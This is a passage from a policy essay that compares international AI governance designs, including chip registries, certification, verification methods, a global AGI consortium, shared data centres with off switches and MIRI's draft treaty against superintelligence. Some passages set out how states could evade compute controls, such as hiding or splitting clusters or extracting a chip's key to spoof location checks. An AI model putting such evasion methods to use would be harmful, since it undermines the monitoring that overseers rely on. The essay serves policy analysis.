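Three designs would adapt parts of this system to AI. To compare them, imagine a rich country, Arvania, that has imported 100,000 advanced chips. It lets a local company start a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP without the safety assessment that international rules require. If each chip performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100 in practice, the run takes 29 days.

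*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes the design closest to the nuclear system. An International AI Agency would write standards, monitor compliance and help countries benefit from AI. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, which would serve the same function as the NPT, members would sell large numbers of advanced chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant.

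In Belfield's five-phase plan, the agency would grow out of work governments have already begun. National institutes would test frontier models, share what they learned and settle on common methods. AI summits would then turn these methods into standards, ideally with a permanent secretariat to follow up between meetings. Monitoring would start with simple checks, such as whether a company had published the safety policy it promised and whether its security matched that policy. Remote checks on chips would come next, and visits to data centres last. Belfield notes that the IAEA took thirteen years to agree on its model inspection agreement. The network of safety institutes, which runs joint tests, has reached about the second phase.

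The chips agreement would develop in four phases:

1. Every advanced chip gets a unique identity, and a registry records each owner from factory to scrapheap. At first, the registry could work with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
2. A chain of custody makes the last recorded holder responsible for any chip that goes missing, and auditors make random checks.
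3. Manufacturers build security features into new chips.
4. Members stop selling advanced chips to countries outside the agency's system.

A small group of countries could start such an agreement, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea dominate the supply chain for advanced AI chips. The rules would not affect most of the electronics industry, since these chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 chips. A country could not evade the agreement for long by stockpiling, because each generation of chips soon falls behind the next.

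In Arvania's case, the registry would show where the 100,000 chips were, and the agency would ask what they were being used for. If Arvania refused to answer, the agency would declare it non-compliant and members would stop its chip deliveries. That would badly hurt a company that needs new chips every year or two to keep up. But the run would be over in 29 days, and sanctions over Natanz came more than four years after the site was exposed.

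One of the built-in features, a version of the kill switches described in the previous section, could work fast enough. Members could slow or stop Arvania's chips during the run by withholding the signed approvals the chips needed. Older chips without the feature would keep working, so this method would become available only as countries replaced their hardware.

Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies and exclude China, partly because of fears about espionage. China's absence makes the agency easier to found but much less useful, since it could not tell the US government whether Chinese companies were following the rules. He argues that the agreement would at least offer China a way to regain access to chips, whereas export controls only cut off that access.

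The Chinese government would be hard to persuade. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* (2025), a report by a China-based organisation with many Chinese companies and institutes among its contributors, describes export controls as part of a "zero-sum game mindset" that leaves less room for cooperation. It calls for a framework centred on the United Nations. Many Chinese officials would see a chips agreement run by the United States and four of its partners as the same export controls with inspections added.

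### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would inspect governments and leave companies to national regulators. It would certify countries whose laws and regulators met minimum standards. Foreign inspectors would rarely need to see a company's secrets, which matters to governments worried about losing their lead. A country that could not afford its own inspectors could ask the organization to monitor companies on its behalf.

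Certified countries would enforce the rules through trade. They would ban imports of any product whose supply chain included AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse to sell that country chips. After a transition period, the organization could make these bans a condition of certification.

That last rule addresses a common problem with sanctions. Each government would normally prefer that others punish Arvania while its own companies keep trading there. Under the certification rule, a country that kept trading would risk losing its own certificate. Enforcement would therefore be the default, and governments would have to act together to avoid it.

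The organization would withdraw Arvania's certificate once it found that the regulator had allowed the training run without an assessment. Arvania's software companies would lose their main foreign customers, and its carmakers might too if they had used the company's AI to design their cars.

Some evidence suggests that bad ratings harm a country's economy. The Financial Action Task Force, one of the models for the plan, sets rules against money laundering and lists countries that fall short. Kida and Paetzold, in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), estimated for the International Monetary Fund that being put on the "grey list" reduces the money flowing into a country by 7.6% of GDP on average. But listing a large country is harder. The Task Force suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but resisted Ukraine's calls that year to blacklist it. European governments would find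 it harder still to ban every product that contained American AI.

Customs officers also cannot tell by looking at a car whether AI helped design it. They would need paperwork from every supplier, and Arvanian companies could route their AI services through a certified country. A ban on direct sales of AI services would be easier to enforce but would cost Arvania less.

The plan leaves out AI that a government builds for its armed forces or intelligence services. Trager and colleagues argue that military limits will take longer to negotiate and that civilian rules would give governments practice. Starting with civilian AI was sensible in 2023, because private companies were doing most frontier work. But Arvania could escape the rules by handing the training run to its army. In a serious race, the exemption would give governments another reason to take over their AI companies.

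### OpenAI's international standards

OpenAI called for several kinds of international body in 2026, and the powers it asked for shrank between June and September. In May, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, suggested that countries including China could build a global organisation. *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (Claims Journal, 2026), which reported his suggestion, compares such a body to the IAEA. In June, Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted an international organisation that would make it possible to slow frontier development when necessary, Gizmodo reported. In July, Altman proposed a US-led forum that would set standards and give the technology to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", according to *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (SiliconANGLE, 2026).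 Belfield proposes a similar reward, but with access to chips instead of AI.

The plan that OpenAI published on 21 September, two days before Altman was due to address the UN Security Council, contains neither a brake nor a reward. According to *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, would lead the drafting of technical standards with national industry bodies, building on the safety institutes of ten other countries, from Canada and Japan to India and Kenya. Each government would then decide whether to write the standards into its own law. OpenAI stresses that the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements".

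The standards would cover three subjects:

- how to measure progress towards AI that improves itself, including how much research inside a company AI already does on its own
- how people should oversee automated research, and which processes should trigger an immediate human review
- how to classify, track and report incidents, with common levels of severity

In September the United States and China promised each other a channel for AI incidents but did not define an incident. Curi (2026) reports in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* that OpenAI wants its definitions to cover failures during testing as well as those in the real world. If both governments adopted the same incident scale, an official in Beijing would know what an American warning of a "level four" incident meant. China is not among the countries whose institutes OpenAI lists, so somebody would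 have to negotiate its adoption of the scale separately.

Arvania would have little to fear from these standards. Its company would have broken a rule only if Arvania had adopted them, and Arvania's own courts would then be responsible for enforcement. Other countries could refuse to buy the finished model, but none would have committed to doing so.

OpenAI does want binding rules at the national level. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, had asked Congress less than two weeks earlier for mandatory safety regulation based on what models can do. International standards backed by national laws could work reasonably well among countries that all want to regulate, as they do in aviation, but they would not restrain a country that doesn't. Their political advantage is that this is the only one of the three designs the current American government might accept, since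 it has rejected any global body with power over AI.

### What inspectors could detect

An agency with inspectors needs ways to find out what happens inside data centres. The table compares the main methods.

| Method | What it can detect | What it would miss | State of readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns advanced chips, and which have gone missing | Chips from makers outside the system; what any chip is doing | No international registry, but a few companies hold most of the records |
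| Satellite images and power use | Very large data centres | Small or disguised sites; the purpose of the computing | Researchers already do this |
| Usage reports | Heavy computing that a company has not declared | False reports; runs split across many sites | Technically simple, but no international system |
| Inspections | Missing chips and tampering with monitoring equipment | Work between visits; sites that nobody knows about | Possible wherever a government agrees |
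| Location checks in chips | Chips that someone has moved abroad | What the chip is computing | Nvidia announced optional software in December 2025 |
| Proof of what a chip computed | Training that differs from what the company declared | Anything on chips without the feature | Research stage |

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing power equals that of about 17 million H100s. Suppose a registry listed that many chips and smugglers had diverted 100,000 of them. Inspectors who looked for 510 chips chosen at random from the registry would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. It would be harder to stop a company from moving a chip into place before the inspector arrives, and to prove that a missing chip had not been broken and thrown away.

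A location check relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a puzzle that only that chip can answer and times the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal has to go both ways, so a chip that answers a server in Frankfurt within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres. A reply from Beijing would take at least 50 milliseconds. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and answers from a computer near Frankfurt.

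*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes a way for inspectors to check what AI chips are being used for. Chips would occasionally store a short fingerprint of the model weights. The company would keep a record of how it trained the model, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the training on their own machines to see whether they got the same fingerprints. A company could not easily invent an innocent training history that produced the fingerprints of a forbidden run. But it would have to show inspectors some of its data and methods, or do the checking in a secure facility that both sides trusted.

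Trust is also a problem for monitoring and controls built into chips. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained back doors. Nvidia said they did not, and it has opposed built-in off switches because hackers could use them too. Neither China nor the United States would be likely to accept activity records produced by the other's chips.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues assessed six largely independent layers of checks. One is security features inside the chips. Two use monitoring devices that inspectors attach to the chips, which might suit rivals better because both sides could examine the devices first. The other three rely on people, through measures such as whistleblower protections. The researchers concluded that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI development and use,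 but that some of the technology does not exist yet and some has not been tested against a determined attacker.

Several weak checks can together deter cheating. In the two-state game described earlier, a state no longer gains by cheating once inspectors catch more than 62.5% of secret sprints. Three independent methods that each catch 30% would together catch about 66%, which is just enough. But they would have to catch cheating early, and they may not be independent, since a state that can keep a sprint out of the registry might also be able to keep it out of the usage reports.

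### Should red lines come first?

Some campaigners want governments to agree on what AI must never do before they debate an agency. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the UN in September 2025, asked governments to reach such an agreement, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Possible red lines include AI control over nuclear weapons and AI systems that copy themselves without permission. Less than a month before the deadline, governments have not reached an agreement.

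Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü signed. Robinson chaired the Elders, a group of former leaders, when it called in 2023 for an AI agency like the IAEA. Üzümcü ran the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects chemical plants and verified the destruction of the world's declared chemical weapons. In February 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested a different combination, with a CERN-like project for AGI research, an IAEA-like institute to monitor unsafe projects, and something like a technical UN above them.

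One reason to start with red lines is that governments that disagree about most of AI policy can still agree on a few outcomes to avoid, as Biden and Xi did when they affirmed human control over nuclear weapons. Another is that an inspectorate without an agreed rule could spend years discussing its own procedures, because it needs to know what it is looking for before it can decide how many inspectors to hire and what access to demand.

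Governments have created inspectorates both before and after agreeing on rules. They banned the use of chemical weapons in 1925, but the inspectorate did not open until 1997. They banned biological weapons in 1972 without creating an inspectorate, and the Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme. Negotiators later tried to add inspections, but the American drug industry lobbied against them to protect its trade secrets, and the United States rejected the draft in 2001. The nuclear inspectorate opened eleven years before governments signed the NPT.

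So a red line can last for decades without anyone able to check it, which is a reason to choose the first ones carefully. Inspectors could discover a training run above an agreed size by counting chips and measuring power, but these methods would not show whether a military had connected an AI system to its missiles. Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth, whose work on military AI appears in Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, suggest limiting specific capabilities that both sides want to restrict and can verify. By that standard, a limit on training is a better first task for an inspectorate than most items on the campaigners' list. The ban on AI control of nuclear weapons is still worth having as a promise, since neither side gains much by breaking it.

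### Is AI enough like nuclear technology?

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that most of those discussing an "IAEA for AI" stress how different the two technologies are.

A trained model is a file, so inspectors can't weigh it as they can uranium, but Belfield replies that training one is very physical. He expects the largest training run in 2030 to need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people. The supply chain for AI chips is also more concentrated than the nuclear one. Only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making AI chips, while between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the sensitive nuclear goods under export controls.

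This answers the objection for training but not for what happens to the model afterwards. Stealing uranium reduces the stock, but a thief can copy model weights without removing the original and send the copy anywhere. Inspectors who arrived after the theft would find every chip where it should be. An AI agency would therefore need strict rules on how companies protect weights, which would matter as much as its rules on training.

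Governments ran the first nuclear programmes, but companies build frontier AI and have trade secrets to protect. Industry resistance helped defeat proposals for biological weapons inspections. In other ways, private ownership makes inspection easier. Companies publish accounts, sell to the public and lose staff to competitors, so hiding a huge project is harder for them than for an army. There are also only five to ten companies at the frontier, while the IAEA covers about 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations.

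**Speed.** A bomb needs about as much plutonium today as it did in 1970, but the computing power needed to train an AI model of a given ability keeps falling. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that it halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes a month to train on Arvania's 100,000 chips today would take a month on 12,500 chips in two years. AI that automates research could speed this up further.

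Belfield expects the compute threshold to rise so that it keeps covering only the few largest training runs. But if a particular ability is dangerous, such as designing a new virus, the threshold for it has to fall as training gets cheaper, which conflicts with his plan. An agency would probably need two thresholds, and the falling one would bring more and more companies under inspection. Registering chips would give the agency more time in this case, but not permanent control.

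Hiroshima left no doubt about what a nuclear weapon could do, and critics point out that governments don't share a comparable view of the danger from AI. Belfield thinks tests of frontier models will provide the evidence. Tests have produced a good deal of it since he wrote, especially on hacking, but test results persuade fewer people than a disaster does.

The NPT lets five countries keep weapons that it forbids to everyone else. India objected to this unequal treatment, refused to sign, and built its own bomb. A chips agreement run by the countries that make the chips would attract the same complaint, and Belfield expects importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to resent it. Poorer countries might ask why they should accept inspectors in exchange for technology they cannot afford.

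Both designs with enforcement powers offer countries something in return. Belfield's agency would help them develop skills and gain access to computing power. Trager and colleagues want non-frontier states on the governing board and a body that shares safe AI technology. Whether these offers would satisfy countries depends on the budget, which neither plan gives. The IAEA's experience suggests that the help has to be real, because governments that get cancer clinics from an agency have a reason to defend it.

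Hatz defends the analogy on other grounds, arguing that nuclear history gives people a vocabulary for discussing rivalry, shows them what fails, and makes bold proposals seem less absurd. Even differences between the technologies can be useful, because it helps to know that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. These are good reasons to study nuclear history, but they do not show that an AI agency would work, and Hatz does not claim that they do.

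The comparison is weakest on who gets inspected. The IAEA mainly checks countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, and it has never policed the arsenals of the five countries that the NPT allows to have them. An AI agency would have to concentrate on the United States and China, because nearly all frontier AI companies are there. According to work by Boudreaux that Hatz reviews, the NPT also became possible only after the superpowers had become vulnerable to each other and saw a shared interest in stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The United States and China have no such understanding about AI.

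Arms control between the superpowers is therefore a closer precedent than the IAEA. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years, and Soviet inspectors lived beside a plant in Utah. The Votkinsk factory still made a permitted missile whose first stage looked like that of a banned one. The Americans could scan containers leaving the factory to identify the missile inside without learning its full design.

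Hickey, whose work Hatz also reviews, concludes that governments should make permitted and forbidden AI systems easier to tell apart. For example, a company could do its large training runs in some buildings and serve customers from others, where the connections between chips are limited. Chinese inspectors could then check the wiring of an American data centre without seeing any of the company's models, and American inspectors could do the same in China. Only the two governments would need to agree to this exchange, and they could invite an international agency in later.

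## Global arrangements that end competition

Two designs go further than an international regulator and would end competition to build the most advanced AI. One would give a single worldwide organisation the sole right to build it, and the other would ban everyone from building it. Governments discussed a version of each for atomic bombs in 1946 and could not agree on either.

### The Baruch Plan

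In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, but its scientists expected other countries to build them within years. An advisory group that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer told the State Department that inspections alone would not prevent this. If countries ran their own uranium mines and enrichment plants, inspectors would have to guess what each government meant to do with the material. But any country that started its own mine or plant would obviously be breaking the rules if an international authority owned them all.

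Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States, presented a version of this idea to the UN on 14 June 1946. Under his plan, an International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage all nuclear work that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest. Baruch added penalties for any country that built a bomb or seized the authority's plants, and the permanent members of the Security Council would not be able to veto them.

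The United States would wait until the authority was working before it stopped making bombs, disposed of the ones it had and handed over its remaining secrets. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. A treaty would ban atomic weapons, countries would destroy their stocks within three months, and negotiators would settle the details of control afterwards.

Each side asked the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and end its secret bomb programme while the Americans still had bombs. It would also have had no veto over punishment, in a UN where most members sided with Washington. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have had to destroy the only atomic bombs and trust that nobody was making more. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten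 votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in 1949.

The order of steps might be easier to agree on for AI. The United States leads China by months, and neither country yet has a system as decisive as the bomb, so both could stop on the same day. Guerreschi, who leads the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, wants Trump to propose a treaty of this kind to China, and is trying to win over about a dozen people who might persuade him.

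### One laboratory for the whole world

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose the closest AI counterpart to Baruch's authority. Their consortium would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. They argue that a model could become dangerous during training, so testing finished models is not enough. Somebody has to watch each large training run and be able to stop it, which is easiest if all the runs happen in one place.

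Members would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP everywhere else. Each government would order cloud companies on its territory, which already measure how much computing their customers use, to refuse larger runs. Members would also keep a directory of advanced chips and stop exporting them to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Enforcement looked manageable in 2023, when the compute researcher Lennart Heim estimated that fewer than 100 organisations, and perhaps only 30, could assemble enough chips for a frontier model.

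The consortium would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, the best model of early 2023, and look for designs that could do the same work and that its researchers could prove safe. It would build more capable models only after it had that proof. If it could not prove a design safe, it would stop and wait for a scientific breakthrough. Nobody has yet proved a large general-purpose model safe, so the consortium might spend many years at the 2023 level, and in practice the arrangement could amount to a ban on more capable models while safety research continued.

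Security would be extreme. The laboratory would sit in a neutral country such as Singapore, and its sensitive systems would be disconnected from the internet. Scientists would work in separate compartments, accept monitoring of their private lives, risk prison for leaks and promise not to do similar work after leaving. Hausenloy and colleagues claim that the Manhattan Project kept its secrets although 130,000 people worked on it, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy.

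The consortium's researchers might find ways to get the same abilities out of a smaller model, which would make models easier to understand. If the method leaked, an outsider could apply it to a large model and get something far more capable. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore want the consortium to vet its safety research before sharing it, even with member countries.

The United States and China might found the consortium and promise that every country could join. All members would observe the moratorium and share the benefits, but only selected scientists would see the most advanced work. The first products would be scientific results from narrow AI, like those of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Sharing such results with one more country costs almost nothing. If the consortium later built safe general-purpose AI, members would also have to divide large profits, and the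 plan's only guidance is that the division should be fair.

It has no voting rule or budget either, and it leaves aside whether governments would ever agree to it. *Taking control* (2023), which pairs the same consortium with a global limit on compute, promises "democratic oversight" of dangerous AI. But that oversight would differ greatly depending on whether the overseers have one vote per country, one vote per person or a veto for the United States and China.

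MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" would give a few states a monopoly on AGI, with one country holding most of the power. Forethought considers this plan more feasible than a global project under the UN and less exposed to deadlock in the Security Council, with fewer concessions to authoritarian governments. The UN project would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, which makes a second project less likely. If the purpose is to end the race, China's membership seems to matter more than the other advantages combined.

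### Shared data centres with many off switches

A 2026 proposal, the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, is designed to create a world monopoly that cannot turn into a tyranny. An International Organization Controlling Compute Resources would gather most frontier compute into a few sites, starting with the largest existing data centres. Its structure is based on the European Coal and Steel Community. In 1952, six countries, some of which had been enemies seven years earlier, used that community to put their coal and steel industries under a common High Authority.

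The organisation would supervise how people use AI as well as how it is trained. Countries would run approved models on the organisation's chips, and the organisation would monitor everything that went into and out of them. As better algorithms reduced the compute needed for training, the compute threshold would fall and more research would have to move to the shared sites. Once the danger had eased, countries would regain control of a growing share of the chips, under quotas that took account of population and need.

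*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is the source of the deterrence idea. It describes a regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states sabotage any rival's aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI. The Multi-Sovereign strategy would give every member a part in this deterrence. About 30% of the members, voting together, could switch off the chips at any site. In an extreme case, a single country could bomb a site, so the organisation would build in remote places.

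The threshold for switching off a site is low so that a majority of countries cannot protect a dangerous project. This also gives a lot of power to small countries and to anyone who can win their votes. If every UN member joined, 58 countries would be enough to switch off a site, and the 58 smallest have less than 1% of the world's population. The proposal allows for a higher threshold, even one above half. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but make it easier for the United States or China to gather enough allies to block a shutdown.

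Off switches also share a weakness with MacAskill's kill switches, because a government with soldiers around a data centre has time to remove them. If it does, the strategy relies on missiles. A threat to bomb a data centre might deter a small country, but a threat to bomb one in the United States or China risks nuclear war. The strategy's proponents say the race carries this risk anyway, because a nuclear power that expected a rival to gain permanent dominance might attack while it still could. That may be true, but a formal right to strike would make governments more likely to consider striking.

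### A draft agreement to stop

A ban does not require a world laboratory. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) sets out an early version, which borrows from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The most detailed version, with fifteen annotated articles, is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. In *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version for the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they admit that they are neither policymakers nor experts in international law.

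The ban would last until people could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. The United States and China would run it through an Executive Council that starts with only those two members and decides by consensus. A technical body would look after the details, and either country could veto its decisions. The main limits are:

| Activity | Limit | Rule above the limit |
|---|---|---|
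| Training a new model | 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run, which may use only methods on an approved list |
| Training a new model | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement | 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Forbidden |
| Keeping AI chips together | 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025 | Allowed only in declared and monitored facilities |

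These limits are strict. The ban on new models starts at a hundredth of the compute that would trigger Belfield's licensing rules, and a thousandth of MacAskill's limit for projects other than the one he proposes. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, used about four times as much compute as the ban would allow. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can predict how much compute it takes to produce a dangerous model, and because the same amount of compute achieves more every year. People could keep using existing models, including those above the limit. The technical body could exempt applications such as medical AI and self-driving cars.

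Countries would have 120 days to find every group of more than 16 chips and bring it into a declared facility. Large data centres could stay in place under the same owners. Governments would update their list of chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. A broken chip would count as working until the technical body had certified its destruction. Inspectors would remain on site, with cameras and power meters. If they could not tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch those chips off.

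### A training run against the limits

The chip limit and the training limits fit together. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 can perform roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in training, which is realistic but optimistic. Sixteen of them would then need 7.3 days to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. At the same speed, larger clusters get there much sooner:

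| Chips | Time to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP (approval needed) | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (forbidden) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 160 | 17.5 hours | 73 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days |
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours |

The last row fits Arvania, the imaginary country from the discussion of regulators, which has 100,000 imported chips. Its data centre could break the ban within hours, so monthly inspections would be useless. The draft therefore provides for continuous monitoring and would let the technical body limit the speed of the connections between chips. Training a large model requires chips to exchange far more data than answering questions does, so with slow connections Arvania could run its chatbots but would struggle to train new ones.

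Suppose the Arvanian government also hid 160 chips in a warehouse. They would cost about $5 million and reach the forbidden level in 73 days. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 chips but might struggle to find one with fewer than 100. They expect police work, sales records and informers to help find the sites that agencies miss. Informers would get legal protection and asylum abroad. Arvania could also split the 160 chips among ten buildings. The draft counts chips that work together over a network as one cluster, but somebody would still have to notice that these chips were working together.

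A single training run at the draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would not produce superintelligence with today's methods. This leaves a margin, so one undetected warehouse of AI chips would violate the agreement but not yet cause a catastrophe. More efficient algorithms would shrink this margin, so the draft also restricts research.

### Limits on research

The same draft would stop research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also stop work on better AI chips and on training across scattered sites, which would help people avoid the inspectors. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, could continue if it did not add to general abilities.

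Each country would set up an agency to explain the limits to researchers and punish those who broke them. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on the forbidden subjects, track where they worked now, and place auditors in organisations that did similar work. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because few people are involved. In 2025 they estimated that the leading AI companies had about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred were critical.

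One precedent is an American law of 1946 that made information about the design of atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even outside government. Another is an international centre that, from 1994, paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research, so that they would have less reason to work for countries that wanted a bomb. The second is more encouraging, since rich governments could easily afford to pay 5,000 people well. But AI researchers need much less equipment than nuclear scientists, and a good idea for a training method can fit on a page.

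### Violators and outsiders

A government that suspects another of cheating would first ask for an explanation, which would be due within five days. The Executive Council could then order surprise inspections, up to 20 a year in any one country, with access within 24 hours. If it found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks and air strikes on data centres. That member would have to explain its reasons publicly and stop once the danger had passed, and the other members promise not to retaliate.

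Countries that did not join could not buy AI chips or the machines for making them, though they could still rent monitored chips in member countries. They would also be subject to Protective Actions. A member could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. This condition is meant to prevent a repeat of North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, when it kept everything it needed for a bomb.

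MIRI has defended military enforcement for some time. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", as MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes. Governments sometimes attack weapons programmes, as Israel and the United States did when they bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, but in that case Iran had not agreed by treaty not to retaliate.

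The draft is weaker than Baruch's plan on surprise inspections, which need the consent of both Council members even when the suspected site belongs to one of them. The United States could block an inspection in Texas, and China could block one in Inner Mongolia. The other country would then have to rely on its own spies and satellites, which the draft encourages, and after that on its right to take Protective Actions. The two countries probably would not sign without this veto, since Stalin refused to give up his. But the veto leaves few options between a blocked inspection and an attack, so the draft would be safer if it required an inspection whenever either country asked for one.

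### Can governments ban something that doesn't exist?

Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote the consortium plan, now leads ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban. In June, Miotti (2026) argued in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. He also thinks governments could monitor and enforce a ban. A reader of Persuasion, the magazine that published him, objected that malicious AI might not need the largest facilities. In September, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments not to wait for "another warning shot".

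Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* replied that "You can't ban something that doesn't exist" and called runaway AI a persistent trope of science fiction. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has made a similar objection for years. In 2024 he compared working on how to control superintelligence to worrying in 1925 about how to control airliners that carried hundreds of people across oceans at nearly the speed of sound.

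In a 1995 protocol, governments banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them. Scher and colleagues cite the ban as a precedent. But blinding lasers were a much easier case than AI, because everyone knew what such a laser would be and no large industry depended on making them.

The objection does apply to the definition of superintelligence. The MIRI draft defines it as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and nobody could safely test a model for that. The draft therefore treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors can count operations instead of testing what a model can do. But the ban also covers many ordinary models, and a government that agrees with LeCun would see it as giving up useful products to prevent something imaginary. A better definition would not settle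 this disagreement, because it is about how close the danger is.

### Better algorithms and AI researchers

Scher and colleagues assume that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year, or 81-fold in four years. The 16 chips that anyone may own would then do in nine days what takes them two years now. The consortium and the Multi-Sovereign strategy would lower their thresholds in response, but the thresholds would eventually be low enough to cover ordinary computers, which no government could monitor without watching everybody.

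MIRI's research limits are meant to slow this down. If they cut the improvement to 1.3-fold a year, the same 16 chips would still need more than eight months after four years. That would be a large success, but the limits would have to work in every country at once, and the people they restrict might need only a computer and an idea. A single breakthrough could also cancel their effect. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, saved about two years of normal progress when it appeared.

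A newer problem is that AI now does some AI research. The draft controls training but leaves people free to use existing models, because in August 2025 those models did not seem able to speed up AI research very much. The draft warns that a ban would also have to control the use of models once they could do so. If AI is now speeding up research as much as Amodei says, a ban signed today would need inspectors to check what people ask existing models to do, as well as whether anyone is training a new one.

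Monitoring the use of closed models is possible, since companies already look for customers who ask for help with biological weapons. Open models are harder to monitor, because anyone can download them and some run on fewer than 16 chips. An agreement could stop companies from publishing better open models, but it could not recall the copies people already have. This suggests that a ban will become more intrusive and less effective with each year that governments wait.

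### Who would hold the power?

According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, if AI improves fast enough after the first project builds AGI, that project could become a world government without anyone planning it. The project could have millions of AI workers doing research, could earn more than any country, and could design better weapons than any army has. Governments would still exist, but they would depend on the project for their economies and defence, so they would find it hard to refuse its leaders.

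The consortium is especially exposed to this, because its members would have outlawed every rival. Forethought would rather see a coalition of democracies build AGI under openly temporary rules, with large benefits for outsiders and believable promises to respect their sovereignty. This conflicts with the case for including China, which would otherwise remain a competitor. But including China would give a dictatorship a share of control over a possible world government. The off switches in the Multi-Sovereign strategy are meant to avoid this choice, but they depend on the hardware being reliable.

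A ban avoids a world government run by an AI project, because no such project would exist. It would still concentrate power, because the two members of the Executive Council could amend the agreement by themselves. All other countries could make suggestions, and those that disliked a change could leave only by giving up their chips. Governments would also have new reasons to track researchers and search data centres, and some would use those reasons against their critics.

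Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. But that comparison depends on someone building a superintelligence that obeys its owners, which Scher and colleagues do not expect companies to manage soon. Their better argument is that governments can reverse a ban. If the Council abuses its position, governments can end the agreement and be roughly where they started, whereas a government or company with an obedient superintelligence might never have to give up power.

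### What the world would give up

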